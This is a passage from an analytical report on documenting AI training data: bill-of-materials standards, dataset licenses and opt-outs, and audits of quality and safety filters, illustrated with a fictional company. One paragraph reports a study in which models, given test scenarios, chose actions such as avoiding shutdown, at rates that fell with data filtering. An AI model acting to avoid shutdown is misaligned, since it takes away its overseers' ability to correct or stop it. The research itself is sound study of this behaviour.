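A valid entry can still be nearly empty. SPDX's *Dataset* page requires each dataset to have exactly one "declared" license, which the supplier states, and exactly one "concluded" license, which the record's author believes applies. But the author may enter "NoAssertion" for either. The field for the collection process holds free text, so WeatherDesk could fill it with details from its log or with the words "publicly available sources". A program that checks the file's format would accept either entry.

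### Where datasets differ from software

CISA counts something as a dependency only if a component needs it to work. WeatherDesk's forecast program can't download anything without FetchLib, but its model would work as before if the company deleted all its magazine articles after training. Training data therefore isn't a dependency of the model under CISA's definition. Even if it were, CISA lets authors leave out non-code files.

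The G7 agencies widened the definition to cover something "largely derived" from something else. That would include a filtered copy of a dataset, but perhaps not a small component, such as the school math problems that Marin's team found inside Dolmino. SPDX handles this better with a "trainedOn" relationship, which connects a model to its data without implying that the model needs the data to run.

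CISA defines a hash for a single executable file, which makes the definition hard to apply to datasets. The G7 agencies changed this to a hash "over the dataset file", which works for a dataset stored in one archive but not for one made up of a million separate pages. WeatherDesk could pack the pages into an archive and hash that, but if the hash later changed, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had replaced one page or all of them. A manifest with a hash for each page would show which pages had changed.

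The G7 list has no field for the algorithm that produced a dataset's hash, although it has one for models. This looks like an oversight, since CISA calls that information "critical for making component hashes useful".

Identifiers are a bigger problem. CISA recommends common software identifiers such as the Package-URL. The Package-URL for one version of a Python library, "pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3", gives the registry (PyPI), the library's name and the version. This works because PyPI doesn't let two projects share a name and normally keeps old versions available, so everyone who uses the identifier means the same thing.

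The G7 agencies suggest recording a web address or a similar reference for each dataset. An address only shows where the data was, and its owner can later put different data there. A purchased collection may have no public address. Changes are less of a problem for datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, because the site keeps earlier versions, but it can't do that for a company's private crawl.

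The lack of shared identifiers matters when somebody finds a problem in a dataset. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford investigation that found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset. A company checking which of its models were trained on LAION-5B would be in the same position as the hospital searching for CryptoCore. It could search its bills of materials for the name, but it would miss a model trained on a smaller dataset extracted from LAION-5B unless the entry for that dataset named LAION-5B as its source.

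It might also need to know which version of a dataset a model had used, for instance if the dataset's makers had removed the illegal images from a later release. The G7 list includes a version and a timestamp for models but not for datasets. A developer could therefore fill in all ten elements for Common Crawl without specifying which crawl it used. Researchers found the same gap in the EU summaries. All three formats have a version field, so a developer can easily avoid this weakness of the G7 list.

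A web crawl may not have versions. If WeatherDesk's crawler adds and replaces pages every night, nobody publishes a "version 2". *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests a time-stamped release identifier for datasets that change constantly. CISA discusses a similar problem with cloud software, which can change so often that customers would receive more SBOMs than they could handle, and mentions capturing snapshots.

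A pipeline log suits this approach well, because WeatherDesk could use a date and a manifest hash as the version of the set of pages read in a particular run. An outsider couldn't download the same pages again, but anyone with a copy could check whether it matched the hash.

### Where generators get their information

Several tools now produce AI bills of materials automatically. Most of the evidence about them concerns a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the tool collects information from the model's page, including its settings, license label and model card (a description written by whoever uploaded the model). It puts the results into a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

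Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran this tool on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and analyzed 97,940 of the resulting files. The average score was 54.31, and no file scored above 68.7. The table shows how often the files contained some of the fields:

| Field | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Format name and serial number | 100% |
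| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the files are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as the format's name, that the tool filled in every time. The files averaged under 20% in the category that includes datasets and limitations. Almost all of them had a description, but all but 211 of the descriptions were only placeholder text.

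The tool probably missed some information that uploaders had provided. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every file, and it is hard to believe that none of the uploaders had described what their model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Some model cards may therefore mention datasets that the tool didn't pick up, which would make the 39% an underestimate of how often uploaders disclose them.

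The results also depend on how much the uploader wrote. Among models with a link to a research paper, 65% of the files listed datasets, compared with 35% for other models. But a high score doesn't mean the uploader knows much about the training data. Many of the 269 files with the top score were for redistributed or compressed copies of well-known models such as Meta's Llama, and the people who upload such copies usually had no part in training the originals.

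The tool's output is mostly a written disclosure in machine-readable form. If a WeatherDesk employee wrote on the model's page that it was trained mainly on web data, the tool could copy the statement but couldn't detect that most of the training data came from a magazine. Vandendriessche and colleagues likewise call model cards in general "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". They also criticize ALOHA, another generator for Hugging Face models, because it runs after training has finished and can't detect processing that the developer didn't report.

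Converting a disclosure this way still has some value because researchers can search thousands of files for a dataset's name much faster than they can read the model cards, and can easily count empty fields. But Erfan and colleagues measured whether the fields were filled in, not whether the contents were true, so their figures can't be compared with the precision and recall of SBOM tools.

Other generators draw more directly on records of the training run. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes some information from MLflow's records and uses a language model to write the rest from code and documentation. The researchers added MLflow tracking to eight open-source projects, generated 124 fields, and rated 59% of them perfect and 32% good. Fields copied from structured records, such as training settings and test results, were consistently perfect. In the descriptive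 fields, the language model sometimes invented facts or lost context.

This was a small, preliminary test in which the tool's makers graded their own output. The pattern is still plausible, and it matches the table of G7 elements, where programs can supply the hash and the statistics but have more trouble with descriptions. AIGen also describes datasets on the website Kaggle from their column headings and published details, without opening the full files.

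The prototype AIBoMGen does handle the data itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues designed it to run the training and hash the dataset, the finished model and other files as it does so. To keep users from interfering with the record, the platform doesn't let them run their own code. It supports only certain kinds of training, on tables and images, so it is far from a pipeline like Olmo 3's. Because users upload the dataset, the platform can identify the exact file but relies on the user's account of where it came from.

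### How far adoption has got

Companies have begun to use AI bills of materials, but they haven't agreed on what to put in them. In a memo, Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for making them, and that more than one major contractor claims to keep them internally, partly in anticipation of government requirements. The memo gives no estimate of how many organizations use AI bills of materials. It is well informed, since Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, but it is also an argument for wider adoption.

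Friedman and Leiserson don't think the G7 list can serve as a baseline. They point out that the G7 agencies describe it as not mandatory, but this isn't a very convincing reason, because CISA's minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs don't create requirements either. Their stronger objections are that some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently, and that the G7 agencies didn't develop the list with industry and researchers in an open process like the one the US government had used for SBOMs.

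Their own proposal includes a version or date for each dataset, and it lists the supplier, who gave the developer the data, separately from the creator. WeatherDesk could name the supplier of every dataset, even if it didn't know the creator. They consider four other fields important but too hard to standardize for now: the data's original sources, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin, and its processing history.

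A pipeline log would be best at recording the processing history. Friedman and Leiserson object that the terms for cleaning and filtering "are not well defined in 2026", and that a company may not know what happened to data before it arrived. A log would solve neither problem by itself. If one developer logged a step as "quality filter" and another logged the same step as "curation", a customer's software couldn't compare the two entries.

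Friedman and Leiserson expect information about the data's origins to be unavailable for many of the most widely used models, because the companies behind them treat training data as a trade secret. They would still include fields for this information and have suppliers state explicitly what is missing, hoping that customers will start to object to the gaps.

Friedman and Leiserson recommend agreeing on the fields of an AI bill of materials before requiring a full one. In the meantime, contracts could require AI vendors to keep an internal inventory of their models and datasets and to answer customers' questions about it. The vendor could fill this inventory from a log. Customers wouldn't see the inventory, so, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, they would have to rely on the vendor's attestation that it exists and is good enough.

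## What a log can and cannot say about licenses and rights

The third premise is that a log serves the purposes of disclosure, one of which is to show readers whether the developer had the right to use someone's work.

In a license, the owner of a work tells others what they may do with it and on what conditions. A license label, such as "Apache-2.0", is the short name for the license that people attach to a file or web page. A program can copy the label instantly, but determining what use of the work is permitted takes legal analysis, and the permitted use may be narrower or broader than the label suggests.

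### What the right depends on

Only the copyright owner, or somebody with the owner's permission, can license a work. WeatherDesk's log could include the number of its contract with the magazine publisher. But if the publisher had only bought the right to print a freelance writer's article once, the publisher couldn't sell WeatherDesk the right to train a model on it. Ownership of datasets can also be unclear. Mahari, Chen and colleagues write in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that most developers seem to assume they alone own the datasets they create, although this depends on where the data came from and how they changed it.

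A contract can restrict the use of a work even if its owner has licensed it freely. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, give the example of YouTube, where people can upload videos under a permissive license but the terms of service still forbid outsiders to crawl the site. They treat it as an open question whether platforms can enforce such terms.

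In other cases, a developer may not need a license. US law allows some copying as "fair use", but courts decide this case by case. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points to the different outcomes in Kadrey v. Meta and Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. How a company got a work can matter too, since the court in Bartz v. Anthropic accepted training on books as fair use but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies. The EU's exception for text and data mining works differently, so two companies with identical logs could be in different legal positions because they trained in different countries.

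### What a pipeline can save

A program can't settle these questions, but it can save many of the facts that a lawyer would need:

| Subject | What the pipeline can save | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| License | The text or link shown, and its position on the page | How much of the page it covers, and whether the person who posted it owned the work |
| robots.txt | A copy of the file, or a note that there wasn't one | Whether the owner opted out in another way |
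| Other opt-outs | Any signals that the crawler recognizes | Signals that it doesn't recognize |
| Terms of service | A dated copy | Whether they bind the developer |
| Purchase | The contract number, once an employee has entered it | Whether the contract allows training, and whether the seller had that right to sell |

The row on other opt-outs is hard to fill in accurately. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes the public part of the training data for a Dutch language model. It notes that EU law recognizes machine-readable opt-outs of any kind, and that no readily available crawler can identify them all with an acceptable error rate. A source logged as "no opt-out found" may therefore still have had one.

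The pipeline has to save these facts when it fetches the data, because they can all change. A website owner can edit robots.txt or replace a license at any time. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the licenses they recorded in late 2024 for a large collection of openly licensed text may no longer match the current ones. If a blogger removed a license after WeatherDesk's crawl, the company's saved copy of the page might be the only evidence that the license had been there.

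### Applying opt-outs years later

Good records also let a developer respect an opt-out that came after the crawl. Most developers who follow robots.txt apply the file as it stood on the day of the crawl. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the model's Swiss developers instead applied the files from January 2025 to a large set of pages that others had crawled between 2013 and 2024.

They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web datasets, and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They then downloaded robots.txt from every selected site that was still online and deleted all pages that the file now blocked AI crawlers from collecting, regardless of what year the pages came from. This removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. If they couldn't get a robots.txt file, they treated the site's pages as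 usable.

The method works only if someone has kept the address of each page, which was not the case for some of the images the team added. Xu, Turki and colleagues explain in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that some image datasets include only the address of the image file, which may be on a hosting service unconnected to the image's owner. For these datasets, they recorded that filtering by website was "not technically available".

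Another dataset, MINT-1T, did include page addresses, but the developers still had to decide what to do about websites whose robots.txt they didn't have. Keeping only images from websites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96% of the dataset. They instead dropped only the websites known to have opted out, which removed about 2%. A log could support either rule, but somebody has to decide whether to treat a website with no known opt-out as having consented.

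A saved URL also doesn't show whether a website had opted out by the day of the crawl. A company accused of ignoring an opt-out in 2024 would need a copy of the site's robots.txt from 2024.

### How often the labels are wrong

A log that copies license labels can only be as accurate as the labels, which are often missing or wrong. Mahari and colleagues conducted the first large audit, examining 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. More than 70% of the licenses on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified, which the researchers reduced to 30% by tracing the datasets back to their creators. They also found that 66% of the Hugging Face labels they analyzed put the dataset in a different category of permitted use from the one its creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

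A dataset's license may also conflict with the terms of the websites or AI models that the data came from. Longpre and colleagues checked 3,916 datasets and found that some had a permissive license or none, even though at least some of their sources restricted commercial use. These datasets made up 79% of the text (measured in tokens), 55% of the hours of speech and 65% of the hours of video. For text, the restriction was often a clause in which OpenAI or another company forbids customers to use its models' output to build competing models. The figure for text would be much lower if such clauses were treated as unenforceable.

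The problem gets worse when people build datasets from other datasets. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system to trace datasets back through everything they were made from. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licenses seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still qualified after tracing. That figure depends on the researchers' legal criteria, which also cover the software and AI models used to make a dataset. The system found license terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 datasets, models, programs and other sources it examined, mainly because the rest had no terms available online.

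Labels also change when developers turn datasets into models and models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. Some of the datasets had "share-alike" licenses, which require any adapted version to carry the same terms, but only 3.9% of these datasets led to a model with a share-alike license. When programmers used a model in an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones 35.5% of the time. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift when developers adapted one model into another. When they changed the license of Google's Gemma models, which prohibits certain uses, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't.

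In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), the most recent study from the same group, Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. Permissive licenses survived to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, but every category of license with stricter obligations survived less than 7% of the time.

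The researchers tracked license labels, and a changed label isn't always a violation, so these figures don't show how many developers broke the law. For example, a programmer can release their own code under MIT and still pass on the model's terms separately. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as an adapted version of its training data, which would decide whether a share-alike license applies to it. The sample covers only models whose developers list their training data on Hugging Face, about 7% of the models there.

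Even a correct label may not be enough to comply with a license, because licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on a work to include the license text and copyright notice. In their audit of permissive labels, Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets lacked the full license text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. A pipeline could check for both automatically when it downloads a dataset.

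### A photograph of a hailstorm

Suppose WeatherDesk wants its model to understand pictures as well as text. It downloads StormPages, a fictional collection of web pages about extreme weather, which is labeled "Apache-2.0". One page is a blog post about a hailstorm, with a link at the bottom to CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. The post includes a photograph captioned "Photo: Mara Lund, used with permission".

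The collection includes each page's code, address and crawl date, so WeatherDesk's pipeline can search for licenses itself. It could work like C5, a program described by van Oort and colleagues that finds Creative Commons licenses in web pages. C5 records every such license on a page, where each one appears, and whether they conflict. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, C5 then picks a "best guess". It ranks a license in the page's hidden metadata above an ordinary link, and a link in the header or footer above one in the body.

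For the hailstorm post, the log would contain the following:

| Item | In the log | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | StormPages, version 1.2, its hash, "Apache-2.0" | Whether its compiler had any right to license other people's pages |
| Blog post | Address, crawl date, CC BY 4.0 in the footer, no disagreement | Whether the blogger meant to include the photograph |
| Photograph | Hash, address on an image host, no license of its own | Whether Lund owns it, and what she permitted |
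| Opt-outs | The blog's robots.txt on the day of the download, which blocks nothing | Whether Lund opted out somewhere else |
| Training | Text and photograph, each used twice | Whether WeatherDesk needed permission, and whom it has to credit |

Every entry in the middle column could be correct, including "no disagreement". C5 looks for Creative Commons licenses, and Lund's caption doesn't mention one.

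The compiler can apply the Apache license to their own work, such as the code that came with the collection, but can't use it to give away the blogger's rights. Kandpal and colleagues likewise note that ODC-By, the license of large web datasets such as Dolma and FineWeb, doesn't extend to the individual documents inside them.

The blogger can license the text, but can license Lund's photograph only if Lund agreed to that. "Used with permission" may mean only that she let the blogger display it. In its standard notice, which the software-licensing project AboutCode reproduces with the license, Creative Commons disclaims any warranty about material that the blogger or anyone else releases under that license.

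It is also hard to say what the duty to give credit would mean for a model's answers. WeatherDesk could name the blogger if it republished the post, but nobody has a reliable way to work out which documents influenced a particular answer. WeatherDesk may not need either license if fair use or the EU exception covers the training.

The license on a web page often covers only part of its content. Kandpal and colleagues searched web crawls for pages with Creative Commons marks and then checked the 1,000 websites with the most text by hand. They kept only 537, because the license on many of the others covered only some of the content, such as an embedded image. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer license that applied only to a website's icons. *Common Corpus* (2025) quotes an earlier description of a blog page on which each photograph has a different license.

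To avoid such mistakes, van Oort and colleagues accepted only websites whose licenses they had checked by hand. They started with about 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch text from C5 and kept 37 million words, partly because they also excluded share-alike licenses.

### Which form makes mistakes easier to correct

People also get licenses wrong in written disclosures. The audits are mostly evidence of human error, since people chose the wrong labels. The large developers' disclosures avoid such errors mainly because they are too vague to check.

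Suppose Lund hears about StormPages and complains to WeatherDesk. If the company had only a written statement that it used "openly licensed web pages", its staff would first have to find out whether her photograph was among them. With a log, they could search for the photograph's hash or the blog's address, see which training runs had used it, and leave it out of the next one. The hash would find only exact copies, so they might miss a resized version. Neither record would help them remove the photograph's influence from a model they had already trained.

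A detailed list written by developers can be just as useful as a log for finding license conflicts. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label, and Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications that use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets on its Hugging Face page. Nine of them have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. The researchers could see the mismatch from this list without a log. Few developers write such lists, but a pipeline could produce one every time.

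Logs could also spread corrections quickly. In the same study, 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite license relied on a dataset without one. If the logs identified each dataset precisely, settling the license status of a few popular ones would let many developers update their records. But mistakes would spread just as easily, and a reader might take the same wrong label, copied into thousands of logs, for independent confirmations.

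Software can help find the mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested their system on 216 datasets against an answer key that five legal experts had agreed on. The system scored 81% for finding a dataset's sources and 96% for finding its license terms. Lawyers who did the same task on their own scored 64% and 88%, and took about 40 minutes per dataset, compared with 53 seconds for the system. General-purpose chatbots from September 2024 did much worse, but current ones would probably do better.

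The test measured whether the system could find the right documents, which is easier than deciding what they allow. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, a page about the public version of the service, says that licensed attorneys also check its findings and that the company can't guarantee their accuracy.

Somebody therefore has to make the final decision and write it down. For mixed collections of medical or satellite images, Xu and colleagues approved individual sources or records instead of relying on the collection's overall license. They published their decisions in a spreadsheet with each dataset's version and license. People wrote these entries, but an outsider can challenge any of them because each covers a specific dataset.

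WeatherDesk could add something similar to its log, with one field for the label the program found and another for the reviewer's name, decision and reasons. For the hailstorm post, the second field might contain "Use the text. Leave out the photograph, because we have no license from Lund." That would make the mistake much easier to find and correct, but part of the log would then be a written disclosure.

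### Personal data

Personal data presents the same problem. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) warns that a Creative Commons license doesn't settle questions of privacy or consent. If Lund's photograph showed a neighbor beside a dented car, Lund could license the picture to WeatherDesk without the neighbor's consent.

A log can show what a developer did to remove personal data. *Apertus* used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers, which a pipeline could easily count. It didn't do this for math and code, because the patterns too often matched things that weren't personal data. Such patterns would miss a blog post about a named neighbor's illness. The log would show that the pipeline had checked the post and replaced nothing, and the developer would still have to work out whether privacy law allowed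 it to keep the post.

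## What a log can and cannot say about filtering decisions

Readers of a disclosure may also want to know why a developer removed some data and kept the rest. A filtering decision includes the rule, its threshold and the reason for it. The EU form doesn't cover the choices developers make to improve a model's abilities, so even a basic log would add information.

Suppose WeatherDesk's log has an entry for version 1.3 of a quality classifier, a program that scores pages and drops those below a threshold. The entry shows that the classifier processed 950,000 web pages and removed 570,000 (60%) at a threshold of 0.8. (Other filters removed the remaining 130,000 of the 700,000 pages removed in the worked example.) Even if every number is right, a reader wouldn't know why the company chose 0.8, what else it tried, what kind of writing gets a high score, or whose pages the classifier removed.

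### What a threshold of 0.8 means

To build a quality classifier, a developer usually picks a small reference set of good writing and trains a program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The score is the program's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a page came from the reference set. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the formula:

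score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

Here p is how common a given text is in each collection. A score of 0.8 means that text like this is four times as common in the reference set as on the web. If WeatherDesk swapped encyclopedia articles for forum answers in its reference set, a cutoff of 0.8 would keep different pages. The log could include a hash to identify the reference set, but this would not show why the company chose it.

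Developers may not fully understand their own filters. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered training data more strictly, the small models they trained on it generally got better at answering test questions. But with most reference sets, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. The filter helped mainly by removing bad pages, and the pages it kept didn't closely resemble the reference set. A developer who sincerely wrote "we chose 0.8 to get text like our textbooks" would have been mistaken about what the filter did.

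In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three classifiers meant to find educational pages by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores on a 0-to-5 scale rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a filter that would have rejected the originals. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have made some mistakes, but the classifiers clearly reward style as well as content.

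### Whose text the filters removed

The best-known audit of a filter concerns C4, an English dataset made from an April 2019 web crawl. Its creators dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

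The dialect labels came from a program that was not very reliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check C4 documents that the same program had labeled as African American Language. The speakers found features of it in fewer than half, and many of the other documents were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% figure is therefore only a rough guide to whose pages were filtered out.

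The general pattern has held up better. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on web documents, and 13 of them gave lower average scores to African American Language than to the English typical of white Americans. They compared scores, so their results don't show how many documents a filter would remove at a particular threshold.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also tested the C4 word list, along with three other filters. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged, but the researchers had chosen many of the 500 because the filters disagreed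 on them.

Which group loses most depends on the filter. In an earlier test on Common Crawl, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that the C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter based on web text removed 33.1% of the mentions for women and 44.6% for men. Nobody could predict these differences from a log entry that gives only the filter's name and the total removed.

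### What safety filters change

Developers also use filters to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. On one type of test, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions about the removed subject, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. But they could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

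The researchers chose a word list knowing that it would catch many harmless documents, because they preferred that to missing dangerous ones. This deliberate choice would look the same in a log as a careless one.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI, about 9% of the data, to see whether stories about misbehaving AI make models misbehave. Their test described situations in which an AI could, for example, avoid being shut down. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data lowered the rate more, to 9%. These documents covered situations from the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

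A log with one line per document could miss some kinds of filtering, such as the filtering of individual tokens, because it would list a half-filtered medical article as kept. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens to remove medical knowledge, which made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient in their largest models.

Companies also use such filters for released models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model. The company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

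Developers can also keep toxic text deliberately. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained with some toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to correct in post-training. If a log showed that a developer had kept such text, a reader couldn't tell from the log alone whether the developer had chosen to keep it or had forgotten to run the filter.

### Data that never reached the filter

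WeatherDesk's log records each page that its filter drops, but it can't record pages that a supplier dropped before WeatherDesk downloaded the dataset or pages that nobody collected.

A developer's log can omit filtering that a dataset's supplier has already done. O'Brien and colleagues did not apply their biology filter to the training data for the "unfiltered" model they used for comparison, but that data came from DCLM, a public dataset whose makers had already selected pages with a quality classifier. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes another dataset, whose makers rejected pages from a list of 4.6 million domains before reading them. They also left out Wikipedia because they expected users to add it separately. A developer who didn't know this could train a model with no Wikipedia pages, and the log would contain no decision to exclude them.

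Someone could filter a public dataset to influence other developers' models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, warns that such filtering can affect those models without the developers' knowledge.

Data that nobody collected may matter even more, but a crawler can log only the addresses it found, including those it skipped. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday African American speech than to tweets or song lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of the data more than the filters do.

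A log would still be more useful here than the finished dataset. Dodge and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 pages in C4 hosted in the United States, there were 34 hosted in India and fewer than one in Nigeria. (Many websites use servers abroad, so this is a poor measure of who wrote them.) Nobody can tell from C4 alone whether the crawler missed Nigerian pages or the filters removed them. A log with counts of those pages before and after each filter would make this clear.

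### Keeping what the filter removed

To find out what the word list had done to C4, Dodge and colleagues needed the pages it had removed. They published C4 with and without that filter, along with a version that had only been through a check for English:

| Version of C4 | Documents | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 2.3 terabytes |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 380 gigabytes |
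| All filters | 365 million | 305 gigabytes |

Keeping the pages that the word list removed takes about 25% more space than keeping the finished dataset alone. Keeping everything takes more than seven times as much space as the finished dataset.

Keeping a random sample of rejected pages takes less storage than keeping them all. If WeatherDesk kept 10,000 of its 570,000 rejected pages and 10% of the sample came from personal blogs, the share among all rejected pages would probably be within 0.6 percentage points of 10%. Samples work less well for small groups. If one rejected page in 1,000 was in a particular dialect, the sample would contain only about ten pages in that dialect.

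Counts cover every page and take almost no storage. WeatherDesk's pipeline could count removals by website and by rule, which would make the discussion forum's losses obvious. Counting by type of writer is harder because few pages include that information. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. One widely used set of rules removed 42% of the pages from jewelry designers' websites and 16% of those from counselors' websites. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues want developers to publish such figures for identity groups whenever they release a word list. Someone would first have to choose the groups and find a way to identify them, which risks errors like those in the dialect labels.

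Samples also carry legal risk, since developers often remove data that they shouldn't have. A sample of what a filter for child sexual abuse material removed would be illegal to possess in most countries, and a sample from a privacy filter would be full of personal data. Copyright is also a risk, because the court in Bartz v. Anthropic treated keeping pirated books separately from training on them. A developer could store only counts for these categories and delete other samples after a year or two, but then an outsider couldn't check whether the filter for illegal images had also removed medical photographs.

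### Text written by models and labels written by people

For synthetic data, a pipeline can log the name and version of the model that wrote each document, along with the prompt. Tice and colleagues published the names of the six models that wrote their 15 million documents. Two were versions of Olmo, whose training data is public, but the others included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenAI and Google chose and filtered the training data for those two, and their decisions may have affected the documents in ways that Tice and colleagues could not have logged.

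Commercial developers commonly train models on other models' outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its Inkling model. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, an accurate log of K3's training data would list Fable as a source, but it wouldn't show what Anthropic had trained Fable on.

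Reading the synthetic text may not reveal a problem either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. A log of the prompts would reveal the cause here, but not if the first model had acquired the trait in its own training. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the effect may not be a problem in other kinds of training.

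People also create training data when they label examples or grade a model's answers. A log can contain each label, a code for the person who gave it, and the version of the instructions. Some developers already publish such instructions. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, includes the criteria for labeling the text that trained its quality classifier.

Instructions don't settle what the labels mean, though. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave students the same instructions for rating educational value that a language model had followed. On 100 pages, the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower on the five-point scale. Rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most on these pages, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. In the study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers mostly agreed on whether a text contained features of African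 American Language, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. If a developer logged only the majority's answer, a reader wouldn't see the disagreement.

### Three ways to explain a filter

A pipeline can't log the reason for a threshold, because nobody enters the reason into the pipeline. Developers can fill this gap in three main ways: by publishing the filter's code and settings, writing a short decision record with each change, or describing the dataset afterward in a datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about how they made it.

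Published code lets outsiders test a filter on pages of their own choice, as most of the researchers above did. But it helps people get propaganda or spam past the filter, and it doesn't explain the settings. Kandpal and colleagues write that, for their openly licensed dataset, they used a quality classifier with an "extremely low threshold" to remove noisy text, but they don't give the number there. A log would include the number but wouldn't explain what the filter was for.

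Software teams already use decision records, usually called architecture decision records. The common format, which *Lore* (2026) traces to a 2011 proposal by Nygard, has a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. When a team changes its mind, it marks the old record as superseded and keeps it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the format has no place for who had the authority to decide, what the decision covers, or how somebody could challenge it. With those fields added, WeatherDesk's record might look like this:

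| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Accepted March 12, 2026. Replaces the record for version 1.2 |
| Context | Version 1.2 let through too much spam |
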